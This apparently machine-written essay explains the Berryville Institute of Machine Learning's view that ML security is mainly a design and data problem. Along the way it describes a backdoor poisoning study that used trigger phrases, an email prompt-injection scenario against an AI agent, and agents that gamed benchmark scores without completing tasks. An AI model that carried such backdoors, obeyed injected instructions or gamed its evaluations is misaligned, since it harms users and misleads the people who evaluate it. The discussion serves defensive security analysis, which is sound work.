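# Harold Figueroa and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning on machine learning security as a design and data problem

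## Who BIML and Harold Figueroa are, and what security engineers mean by a design flaw

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small think tank in Berryville, Virginia, that works on the security of machine learning. A machine learning (ML) system is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of a programmer's instructions, together with the data and software around it. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, founded the institute with three associates in January 2019, according to The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)* (2019). Harold Figueroa is a co-founder and a co-author of BIML's main reports. BIML argues that ML systems are insecure mainly because of their design and the data they are built from, and less because of the attacks that make headlines.

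### The institute and its members

McGraw had worked on neural networks as a graduate student around 1990, then spent more than two decades in software security, most of them at the firm Cigital. After retiring, he returned to the ML literature to see what had changed. In McGraw and Farrow's *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), he recalls finding that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security. The institute's name alludes to the Santa Fe Institute.

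BIML's documents differ on who the other founders were. McGraw, Richie Bonett, Figueroa and Victor Shepardson wrote the magazine article that introduced BIML, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019). BIML's press release *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024) named the founders as McGraw, Figueroa, Bonett and Katie McMahon, a former vice president of the music recognition company Shazam. BIML's members meet on Fridays to discuss scientific papers, and BIML adds what they read to an annotated bibliography on its website. Anyone can download and share its major reports for free under Creative Commons licences.

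According to his Lawfare contributor biography, Figueroa earned a master's degree at Cornell's Center for Applied Mathematics, where he worked on image and signal processing, numerical optimization, epidemiology and ecology. He then developed a widely used software platform for monitoring the environment through sound at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. After that he directed machine intelligence research for intelligence work at a government contractor's lab. By March 2024 he was working full-time for BIML. The Lawfare biography describes him as working toward a doctorate, but the title page of BIML's 2020 report has "Ph.D." after his name.

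Almost everything known of Figueroa's views on ML security comes from texts he wrote with others. The longest is McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues' *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020). In January 2024 the group applied the same method to large language models (LLMs), which are ML models trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. That July, Figueroa, McGraw and the security researcher Dan Geer published an essay in Lawfare, "Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off". BIML's most recent paper, "No Security Meter for AI" (May 2026), which Figueroa also co-wrote, argues that no benchmark can certify an AI system as secure. McGraw (2026) lists him second among the paper's four authors in a curriculum vitae from July.

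Particular passages can't be reliably attributed to Figueroa. The 2019 article, for instance, compares noise in ML inputs to a known difficulty in sharpening blurred images, where small errors overwhelm the result unless the analyst weakens or discards the least reliable parts of the signal. That comparison is close to the fields he studied, but four people signed the article, and it doesn't identify who contributed what. McGraw gave the interviews and talks, and the opinions in them are his.

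### HOW and WHAT

McGraw explains machine learning by contrasting "how" with "what." A programmer who knows how to do a task writes the instructions for it. When nobody knows how, a developer can still collect many examples of the task done right and train a machine on them. McGraw described these examples to the security podcast Decipher as a "big pile of what."

The slides of McGraw's *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) use triangles to contrast conventional programming with ML. A conventional programmer tells the computer to look for three intersecting line segments. An ML developer shows it several triangles and hopes that the model solves the problem in a reasonable way, which it may not. In a well-known case that McGraw and colleagues cite in the 2020 report, a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow, because snow separated the two sets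 of photographs.

So the developer ends up with a machine that performs the task, without having learned how the task is done. This is awkward for security engineers, who usually look for mistakes in the HOW, because here the WHAT determined the behaviour. BIML has adopted these terms in its own publications. The newsletter that announced the 2026 paper, for example, recommends "cleaning up our WHAT piles".

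### Bugs and flaws

Nobody mistyped anything in the husky classifier. The training software presumably ran as written. To say what went wrong, BIML borrows a distinction from software security, which Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws*, set out for the IEEE Computer Society. (McGraw was one of the fourteen authors.)

A bug is a local mistake in the code, which a programmer can fix by correcting the line. Their example is an off-by-one error, where a program accesses the list entry next to the correct one. A design flaw is a weakness in how someone chose and connected the parts of a system. Suppose a company's app checks what each user is allowed to do, and that check runs on the user's own computer. Even if every line of the app works as intended, the design is insecure because the user controls the computer and can alter the app.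 The company can't fix this by correcting individual lines and has to move the check to its own server.

In 2006, Crispin Cowan objected to this terminology on the Secure Coding mailing list, arguing that "bug" and "flaw" are exact synonyms and that the real contrast is between implementation flaws and design flaws. He had a point about ordinary English, but BIML's argument depends only on the contrast between implementation and design, which he accepted.

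The share of security problems that comes from each kind is harder to establish. McGraw (2006) opens *Architectural Risk Analysis*, a chapter of his book on software security, by attributing half of all security problems to design flaws. He cites no source for this, so it is best read as an experienced practitioner's estimate. He adds that automated code scanners tend to find bugs, while finding flaws takes human expertise. If that is right, a count of known defects will understate the number of flaws.

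### Penetrate and patch

BIML's members draw on the history of software security. In the 1990s, companies hired a "tiger team" to break into their systems after release, then patched the specific holes the team had used. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1998) called this cycle penetrate-and-patch and argued that companies should instead analyse security-critical code during development. In 2001 he and John Viega published *Building Secure Software*, a book on how to do that, and "building security in" became the slogan for the approach.

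The case for it was partly financial. In *Building Secure Software*, a magazine debate that shares the book's title, McGraw (2002) cited figures from the contractor TRW that put the cost of fixing a defect at more than $10,000 if it was found during testing or maintenance, and less than $1,500 if it was found during requirements, design or coding. He also pointed to the number of vulnerabilities reported to the coordination centre CERT, which rose from under 500 a year before 1999 to almost 2,500 in 2001. These numbers support early repair in general, but the TRW figures cover all kinds of software defects, so they provide little evidence about design flaws in particular.

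His opponent in that debate, Greg Hoglund, agreed that bad software was the root of the problem but defended what he called band-aids, the tools that filter a program's input and block known attacks. He argued that better development would not stop a virus released tomorrow and that developers can never reproduce the complexity of the real world in a lab. McGraw conceded that customers who cannot change the software they buy should use such tools, so the two men differed mostly over where the effort should go.

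McGraw, Figueroa and their co-authors open the 2020 report with this history because they think ML is repeating it. Researchers publish a spectacular attack, the press covers it breathlessly, and attention moves on to the next one. BIML still held this view in 2026, when its *No Security Meter for AI* compared the state of AI security with that of software security in 1998.

The comparison is imperfect because McGraw's advice in 2002 was to fix the broken code, and a trained model has no line of code that contains the mistake. Patching therefore looks even less promising than it did for ordinary software. But building security in is harder too, since a designer cannot specify the learned behaviour directly and has to work instead on the data, who has access to what, and what other programs do with the output.

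### What an architectural risk analysis does

An architectural risk analysis reviews a system's design, part by part and as a whole, and lists what could go wrong and how to limit it. McGraw's 2006 chapter describes the procedure. Analysts first read the design documents and condense them into a one-page diagram of boxes and arrows. This can take a lot of work. When McGraw's firm reviewed the security model of Microsoft's .NET platform, the only high-level description was as long as a book.

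The analysts use this picture to review the design three times. First they check it against known attacks. Then they use general design principles to look for ambiguities, places where people disagree about how the system works. Finally, they look for weaknesses introduced by outside components. They estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. McGraw advises rating likelihood as high, medium or low, because people who use precise percentages end up arguing about decimals. The analysts then rank the risks, recommend countermeasures and report their findings. McGraw wants outsiders involved, since the people who designed a system have usually stopped noticing their own assumptions.

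The 2020 report applies this to a generic ML system. McGraw and colleagues draw it as nine boxes: raw data in the world, the assembly of datasets, the datasets themselves, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm that runs it, and outputs. They list risks under each box, 68 in all, with controls for some. Ten more risks arise only in the system as a whole, bringing the total to 78. Engineers are supposed to map their own system onto the boxes and start from the list, and the report shows how with Google's translation system. The report omits the 2006 procedure's step of estimating each risk's likelihood and cost, because a generic system has no owner and no business to damage. Whoever uses the list has to supply those estimates.

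McGraw and colleagues divide the most important risks into those that involve a deliberate attacker and those that involve an intrinsic design flaw. The second kind arises "when engineers with good intentions screw things up". In one of the report's examples, an engineer tries to improve an image classifier by feeding it the technical data that cameras attach to photographs. If the dog pictures in the training set are all high-resolution stock photos and the cat pictures come mostly from Facebook memes, the model will probably classify images by their camera data rather than by the animals in them. No attacker caused this flaw, but one could exploit it because camera data are easy to change.

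This is why BIML speaks of "machine learning security" and avoids the more common term "adversarial AI". On *Science*, a page on his website, McGraw says that a design-level risk exists even without an adversary, and that insecure systems invite attacks whether or not anyone has discovered them yet.

### Two principles at work

The second half of the 2020 report is about remedies. It applies ten security principles from the 2001 book to ML. The book had adapted them from work by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in the 1970s. Two of the principles show what it means to repair a design.

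Least privilege means granting the minimum access a job requires, for the minimum time. A friend who collects your mail, for example, needs your mailbox key but not your house key. In an ML system, the natural time to apply this principle is when moving from one phase to the next. During training, the system must have access to the training data, some of which may be sensitive. If it doesn't continue learning after training, it no longer requires those data, and engineers can cut the connection. Users never need the training data, and often need only to send a query and receive an answer.

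McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that closing off the database does not protect all the data. Training builds some of it into the model, and an attacker may be able to extract it with well-chosen queries. They suggest further layers of protection, such as removing identifying details before training and keeping a history of each user's queries to block revealing combinations. The principle is also weaker for a system that keeps learning while in use, because its training phase never ends.

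Compartmentalization means breaking a system into separately sealed units so that damage to one does not spread, as with the chambers of a submarine. ML engineers often organise their work as a pipeline, in which each stage hands data to the next. The report warns that the boundaries between these stages, like those between the nine boxes, "often make poor trust boundaries". A trust boundary is a line at which the system checks who or what is crossing. A pipeline stage only divides up the work, so an engineer who wants a trust boundary has to build it separately. If the stage that cleans data and the stage that trains the model run under the same account, an intruder in the first can also reach the second. Software containers, the packages in which engineers commonly ship ML programs, have the same weakness when everything is inside one large container.

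McGraw and colleagues do not oversell the principles. They note that the ten sometimes conflict, and that following all of them guarantees nothing.

### Shostack's review

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling (nearly the same thing as architectural risk analysis), reviewed the report in 2020 in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step toward systematic security analysis of ML. He liked its candour about the principles and thought the separate list of system-wide risks complemented the lists for each component well. He also said that tying threats to elements of the design was somewhat unusual.

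His complaints were about use. Some entries overlap: he could not tell which problems belonged under the confidentiality of raw data and which under its storage. The entries are also different sorts of thing. Some are actions an attacker might take, some are things that could go wrong, and others are consequences, such as legal trouble. The label for tampering with input data is "trustworthiness". The component lists come with controls, but he found none for the system as a whole. And he wanted to know when a team should bring out a list of 78 items, which seemed to him a much longer project than a session with STRIDE, Microsoft's six-letter prompt for categories of attack. (One further complaint, that the authors had not tied their top ten to the full list, was a mistake, and he withdrew it.)

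Shostack considered these to be challenges rather than fatal flaws. He judged the report to be "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though one could build a tool from its core. That seems fair, and it follows from the choice to analyse a generic system. Irius Risk later built such a tool. McGraw reports that the company has used the 78 risks in its threat modelling software, that Google has used them for internal analysis, and that the US Air Force has drawn on them in calls for research proposals. The Irius Risk example is not quite independent, since McGraw chaired the company's technical advisory board from 2020 to 2024.

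## Why BIML puts data first

McGraw and colleagues list nine components in their 2020 report and think a security engineer should look first at the ones that hold data. The table shows how they map the components onto the neural translation system behind Google Translate, and how many of the 78 risks fall under each.

### The nine components

| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks |
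|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Google's internal datasets, with text from Wikipedia and news sites among the sources | 13 |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Software that pairs sentences in two languages and splits words into pieces | 8 |
| 3. Datasets | The sentence pairs, divided into a training set and a test set | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | One neural network to read a sentence and another to write the translation, with a module linking them | 11 |
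| 5. Evaluation | Scores for the quality of the translations | 7 |
| 6. Inputs | Sentences that users want translated | 5 |
| 7. Model | The system's settings and millions of learned numbers | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The Google Translate interface | 5 |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |
| Whole system | | 10 |

(Two entries under the inference algorithm share the number 3, so a count by hand gives six there and 79 overall.)

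The first three components account for 28 of the risks. Raw data can come from a compromised source or be illegal to hold. Assembly can spoil good data, as when a program converts Spanish text to a character set without accents. If an attacker can influence how engineers divide the sentence pairs between training and testing, the test may miss what the attacker wants it to miss.

Several of the 11 risks under the learning algorithm concern sloppy science. McGraw and colleagues warn, for example, that repeating a training run on a supposedly identical chip can produce dramatically different results. Under evaluation they list overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The input risks include adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters, often very slightly, to make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers have used such inputs to make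 an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

The model component covers the risk of reusing a model that somebody else trained, which may contain hidden behaviour. At the inference stage, a system that outputs confidence scores helps an attacker refine the next attempt. An attacker may also intercept the output and change it before it reaches the user.

### The argument for starting with data

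McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they are making a bold claim when they write that "data make up the most important aspects of a system" for anyone trying to secure it. They think the learning algorithm "presents far less of a security risk". They use "data" broadly, to include training examples, test inputs, the model's parameters and whatever users feed the system once it is running.

Their reasoning is scattered through the report, but it comes down to three premises:

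1. An ML system gets its behaviour from data.
2. Much of that data comes from public places that outsiders can alter.
3. Attackers take the easiest route to their goal.

If all three hold, attackers will often go after the data, and defenders should start there.

McGraw likes to illustrate the first premise with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter and soon began posting racist abuse. Tay "learned what it was like to be on Twitter", he remarked in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*. For the second, the 2020 report points out that access controls aren't really feasible when the data are public. The third comes from ordinary security practice. Banks hold more money than convenience stores, but robbers prefer the stores because they are easier to rob.

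Suppose an attacker wants Google's translator to get one phrase wrong, such as the name of a medicine. The attacker publishes web pages in English and Spanish that always pair the phrase with the same wrong translation. Google's software collects the pages, matches up the sentences and puts most of the pairs in the training set. A few go into the test set, where the wrong translation counts as the right answer. The finished system then mistranslates the phrase for everyone, even though Google's software processed the pages as its engineers intended. Guarding the public interface does little to prevent this, because the attack comes in through the training data.

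The first premise is a little too strong. If two chips can turn the same data into very different models, data alone don't determine what a model does. In *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) make the more careful claim that, to a first approximation, ML goes wrong because of the data and the way a model internalises them.

### The top ten and the count

The 2020 report's list of the top ten risks begins with adversarial examples, which attack a finished model, rather than with a data risk. Data poisoning is second. The remaining risks, in order, are manipulation of systems that keep learning in use, attacks through a reused base model, data confidentiality, data trustworthiness, results that nobody can reproduce, overfitting, faults in how engineers encode data, and tampering with output.

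Putting adversarial examples at the top is odd, because McGraw and colleagues complain in the same entry that heavy coverage of them crowds out other important risks. They do not explain the order. They describe the list as what they believe are the top risks, which makes it an informed opinion.

The number of risks listed for each component doesn't show which component is most dangerous either. The learning algorithm has 11, more than any other component except raw data. If more risks meant more danger, the algorithm would be the second most dangerous part of the system, which is the opposite of what BIML thinks. Some of the risks also overlap, as Shostack complained, and a count doesn't measure how often a risk leads to harm or how bad the harm is.

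### How few poisoned documents are enough

Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data to make the trained model misbehave. In 2020, McGraw and colleagues advised engineers to consider what fraction of their training data an attacker could control. Large models seem safe by this measure, since even a tenth of a percent of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant.

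In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of poisoned samples, not a fixed fraction of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models got more text, generally about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

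The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Here the model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

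They measured the effect with perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 34 means the model does about as well as if it were guessing among 34 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. The rise passed 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

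The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results make BIML's second premise more worrying than the 2020 report did. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant them without requiring more of them. Planting them also looks feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is far more text than 250 documents contain.

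But the researchers did not carry out a complete attack on a product. Companies train their models further after pretraining, to make them helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive that. In a related experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complicated behaviour might also take more documents to teach. The defender also has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the dataset and the finished model.

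### Prompt injection

The hardest case for BIML's argument is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This matters most for AI agents, which are LLMs connected to tools for sending messages, running programs or buying things. Suppose an agent summarising its owner's inbox reads an email telling it to forward the other messages to a stranger. If it complies, the attack succeeds within minutes, without the attacker touching the training data, waiting for a new model or hoping that a planted document survives filtering. If attackers take the easiest route, as the third premise says, they would often choose the email.

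McGraw and colleagues count operational input as data, so they could answer that the email is data too. But if data means everything that enters the system, putting data first no longer helps an engineer decide whether to begin with the training set or the inbox.

BIML's emphasis on design is more convincing here. The 2020 report lists the mixing of data with commands as a system-wide risk, and an LLM agent mixes them constantly because it receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Cleaner training data would not separate them, but a designer can again apply the principle of least privilege by limiting what the agent can do after it reads something from an untrusted sender.

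Judging whether poisoning or prompt injection does more damage requires evidence from real incidents. BIML did not base its ranking on incident records, and the poisoning study took place entirely in the laboratory. There is good experimental evidence that poisoning is a threat, but it doesn't establish that engineers should worry about poisoning before prompt injection.

### Recursive pollution and data debt

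BIML's later case for data relies less on attackers. One of the raw-data risks in the 2020 report is "looping", in which a model's output ends up back in its training data. The example is again Google Translate, which supposedly learned from web pages it had translated. The report calls this a rumour in one place and a fact in another. McGraw and colleagues recommended looking for and avoiding such loops.

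By 2024 this small entry had become BIML's main worry. BIML counted 81 risks in its analysis of LLMs that January, and in his interview with Farrow, McGraw called recursive pollution the most important of them. The term refers to wrong model output that enters the training data of later models. For example, an LLM produces a false answer, someone posts it online, and a company collects the page to train its next model. McGraw compared this to the howl of an electric guitar held too close to its amplifier.

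He, Geer and Figueroa write in their essay that "machine learning systems should not eat their own output." They say that only companies that collected their web data by 2021 have collections free of other LLMs' output.

Data debt is BIML's term for the lasting problems caused by training on datasets too large to check or clean. Recursive pollution adds to this debt, but the debt would exist without it because people also write nonsense. McGraw and colleagues say in the essay that nobody has yet built a foundation model (a large general model on which others build applications) from completely clean data, and that cleaning such a dataset may be impossible.

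They contrast this with ordinary software, where careful companies keep their source code in order and can rebuild an old version to find out what went wrong with it. The essay calls for similar practices and tools for training data. The debt is also hard to clear later. The 2020 report notes, in discussing legal demands to delete data, that removing something from a trained model may mean retraining it from scratch, which is often too expensive.

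### Does training on model output ruin models?

Both the essay and the interview cite research led by Ilia Shumailov on what he and his co-authors call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), they fine-tuned a small language model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. For every 64-token passage in the dataset, they had the model predict the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

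The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34 on real text. Training on generated text made this worse by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose a fact appears in a share *q* of all sentences, and a model generates *M* sentences to train its successor. If the model reproduces the original frequencies perfectly, the chance that none of its sentences contains the fact is (1 − *q*)^*M*. For a fact that appears in one of every 10,000 sentences, the chance that a sample of 10,000 omits it is about 37%. A successor trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it, and neither can any later generation. Rare material disappears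 first, and the text becomes more uniform over time.

Models can collapse even if everything they write is true, because collapse is a loss of variety. BIML's worry about recursive pollution is that models' false statements return as training data. Evidence for collapse is therefore only indirect evidence for BIML's claim.

The experiment also discarded all or most of the real data at each step, which developers have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) had already responded to an earlier version of the work in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained series of small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger amount of data did not fully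 explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the originals with an equally large set of generated stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the *i*-th batch is 1/*i* of the accumulated data and adds 1/*i*² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however long the process continues.

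The result is reassuring, but the experiments were small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. Accumulation also worked less well for models that generate faces. These still got worse, though much more slowly, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

### The evidence in 2026

Bad outcomes are still possible in theory. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof that, under some conditions, a model can stop improving if as little as 0.1% of its training data is synthetic (generated by a model). It also concludes that carefully accumulating data can avoid the catastrophic cases. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) considered the more realistic case of many models contaminating one another's data and found that the share of synthetic data mattered most. Using synthetic data from several models instead of one helped a little when all the training data was synthetic,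 and made no difference when half was.

One response is to screen data before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala and Namburi, 2026) presents a tool that estimates how much of a collection is synthetic without knowing which model generated it. In a small fine-tuning test, contamination did not reduce accuracy, so Myakala and Namburi could not tell whether removing the synthetic text would help, but removing too much did carry a risk.

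The leading companies' models show no general decline. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 of the models for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls.

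These figures count against McGraw's 2024 warning that the feedback was "happening fast", at least if he meant that new models would soon become worse overall. But they do not measure pollution, because OpenAI tested its models on its own code, and a model can get better at predicting code while still repeating a false medical claim learned from an older model's output. OpenAI may also have filtered out much of the polluted text or offset the damage with better training methods. To measure recursive pollution directly, researchers would have to trace particular errors from one model's output, through the web, into another model's answers.

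## Why BIML says testing cannot show that a model is secure

Researchers must know what a model was trained on to trace an error in its answers back to another model's output. The companies that build the largest models mostly do not disclose this. Their secrecy is a central concern of BIML's January 2024 report on LLMs, which McGraw wrote with Figueroa, McMahon and Bonett.

### The 23 risks in the black box

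The report's abstract, reproduced in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), singles out the 23 of its 81 risks that come with the foundation model. It describes managing these as the biggest challenge for anyone who wants to use an LLM securely. It calls such a model a black box because users cannot inspect its data, construction or internal workings.

BIML places four of its nine components from 2020 inside the box: dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. The vendor chooses the training data, divides it up and decides when the model is good enough. McGraw said in Decipher's *Q&A* that whoever buys or rents the model accepts the vendor's risk decisions. BIML places the other five components (raw data, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs) outside the box. This somewhat overstates the customer's control,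 because the customer often reaches the model only through the vendor's servers and cannot control what people post on the web.

Suppose a bank rents an LLM to answer questions about mortgages. The bank can decide which documents the assistant reads, whether it can open accounts, and who checks its answers. But the bank can't find out whether the model learned from a forum full of bad tax advice, or whether the vendor's test questions were also in the training data. Training the model further on the bank's own documents would not solve this. In TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, McGraw says such steps do not eliminate the risks in the black box, and open and small models have them too. He told Decipher that LLMs can still be useful for tasks that take a few steps and are kept within very tight limits.

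Adversarial examples came first among the top ten risks in 2020, but recursive pollution and data debt now lead the report's list. McGraw and Farrow also discuss improper use, such as relying on a word predictor for medicine, and prompt manipulation, in which users write prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Data ownership is on the list because people are suing AI companies over the use of their work, and because researchers have extracted almost exact copies of training images from models. The list also includes encoding integrity, because the way software splits up and re-represents data before training can bias the result.

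The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security practitioners, ranks risks differently from BIML. Its 2026 list for LLM applications starts with prompt injection and puts data and model poisoning fifth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The difference is partly one of scope, because OWASP writes for people who build applications, and most of them have to use the model as it is, which is what BIML objects to.

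### Data feudalism

In their Lawfare essay, McGraw and colleagues explain why models are becoming harder to inspect. They compare the internet to a wilderness that its first settlers are now dividing with barbed wire. Large ML companies used to share their data collections freely, but stopped when ChatGPT became popular and the value of the data became clear. Platforms began to limit access to what their users write, and publishers such as the New York Times demanded payment for text that had already been used to train models.

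The essay cites a projection by Pablo Villalobos and others that developers would use up the public supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if datasets kept growing at the same rate. Building an LLM from scratch also cost around $100 million in 2024, so only a few companies had both the data and the money.

McGraw, Geer and Figueroa call this arrangement data feudalism. The companies are the lords, and data are the land. People whose posts and articles make up the data have little say in how companies use their work, and everyone without a huge dataset builds on a lord's model and relies on that lord for protection. A company has a commercial reason to guard its dataset, which keeps competitors out. Guarding it also creates a security problem, because outsiders cannot analyse a model without knowing what it learned from.

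The essay proposes using smaller and more open models instead. A model that can answer questions about anything has more ways to go wrong than one that labels tissue samples. The essay also cites work by David Evans of the University of Virginia and others which suggests that the ability to generalise makes a model susceptible to manipulation. If so, a designer has to decide how much generality to give up for safety. The essay gives the example of pathology, where experts have greatly improved models by selecting data carefully, and cites social scientists who found small fine-tuned models more reliable than general ones for classifying their material.

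Their best example of openness is OLMo, a project that has released data, tools and models from every stage of building an LLM. Meta's Llama models are less open because outsiders cannot retrace how Meta made them, even though it released the weights (the learned numbers).

A small, clean dataset may not be enough to train an LLM. McGraw told Farrow that every case in Virginia's legal history would amount to a "data puddle", far too little to train one, and that nobody knew how small a dataset could be before the method stopped working. A group with such a dataset will therefore often start from someone else's foundation model and take on its 23 risks. OLMo can at least be inspected, but no one has time to read the trillions of words it was trained on.

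### A list of ingredients

As a remedy, BIML proposed in its press release that governments require vendors to disclose how they build their models, what data they use and how the models work. It wanted regulators to deal with foundation models before the applications built on them. For each of the 23 risks, the report suggests how regulators could manage it, or at least see inside the model. Controlling the use of LLMs without controlling their design "is folly", BIML writes in a passage that Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) quotes.

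McGraw compares the proposed regulation to the label on a can of food. A customer who saw 4chan among the ingredients could ask why it was included. He admits that favouring regulation is slightly odd for him. Figueroa co-signed the report's call for regulation. The Lawfare essay, published six months later, calls for transparency about data but does not propose a law.

A label listing the sources of a model's training data would help customers choose. In 2024 BIML found no useful metrics for comparing foundation models, and such a list would be a start. McGraw acknowledges that it would not explain how a model arrives at its answers. It also would not reveal the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues simulated, since 250 poisoned documents could be in a source that the label correctly lists as Wikipedia. To find them, an auditor would need access to the source's documents and some idea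 of what to look for.

### What a passed test proves

If nobody can see inside a model, people can still test it from outside, usually by red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, or by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. McGraw flatly rejects using red teaming to prove safety. "You cannot pen test your way to security", he told Farrow, referring to the penetration tests of the 1990s. He was angry when the White House backed a public exercise in hacking AI models at the DEF CON conference. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, he calls the idea that the government can red team its way out of the problem the dumbest thing he has ever heard.

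On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, McGraw revived his old joke about the "badness-o-meter", a tool that can show how bad things are but means almost nothing when it reads zero. He considers most evaluations and red-team reports to be fancy versions of it.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a tester tries *n* attacks, picked at random from all possible ones, and they all fail. If a share *p* of all possible attacks would succeed, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *n* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.3%. So even after 1,000 failures, the tester can't confidently rule out that three attacks in every thousand work. Real attackers make matters worse because, instead of picking at random, they search for an attack that works and then use it repeatedly.

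Testers mostly use published attacks rather than a random sample, and these provide little information about new ones. McGraw accused the US standards agency NIST of believing that a new system is secure if the known attacks fail. That seems unfair to at least one NIST researcher, Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the agency's catalogue of attacks. He told Dark Reading that practically all existing defences were "limited and incomplete" and that malicious prompts could eventually get past any set of rules.

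Security also depends on the whole system. The bank's mortgage assistant might pass every test while it can only answer questions. If the bank then lets it read customers' emails and move money, a hidden instruction in an email could cause a theft, even though the model hasn't changed. A score for the model alone can't cover both situations.

DEF CON's organisers later shared some of McGraw's doubts. According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, the conference's first "Hackers' Almanack" argued that red teaming alone cannot protect AI systems against new threats because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is too fragmentary. Testers can't report a violation of a rule that nobody has written down, and this problem is separate from the one McGraw raised.

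Tests are still useful for comparing models. If the same team needs an hour to break one model's safeguards and a week to break another's, the second model is probably harder to break in that way. A leaderboard that the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026 separates stronger safeguards from weaker ones, which is more help than customers had in 2024. BIML's argument is much stronger against certifying a model as secure than against ranking models. But a ranking covers only the attacks that were tried, and even the top model may not be secure enough for a bank.

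### The Berkeley audit

BIML's 2026 paper, "No Security Meter for AI", extends the argument about red teaming to benchmarks. In its summary, BIML says that publishing benchmarks contaminates them, because their questions can end up in training data, and that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance. As evidence, it cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who showed that a program could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent AI agent benchmarks without completing any task.

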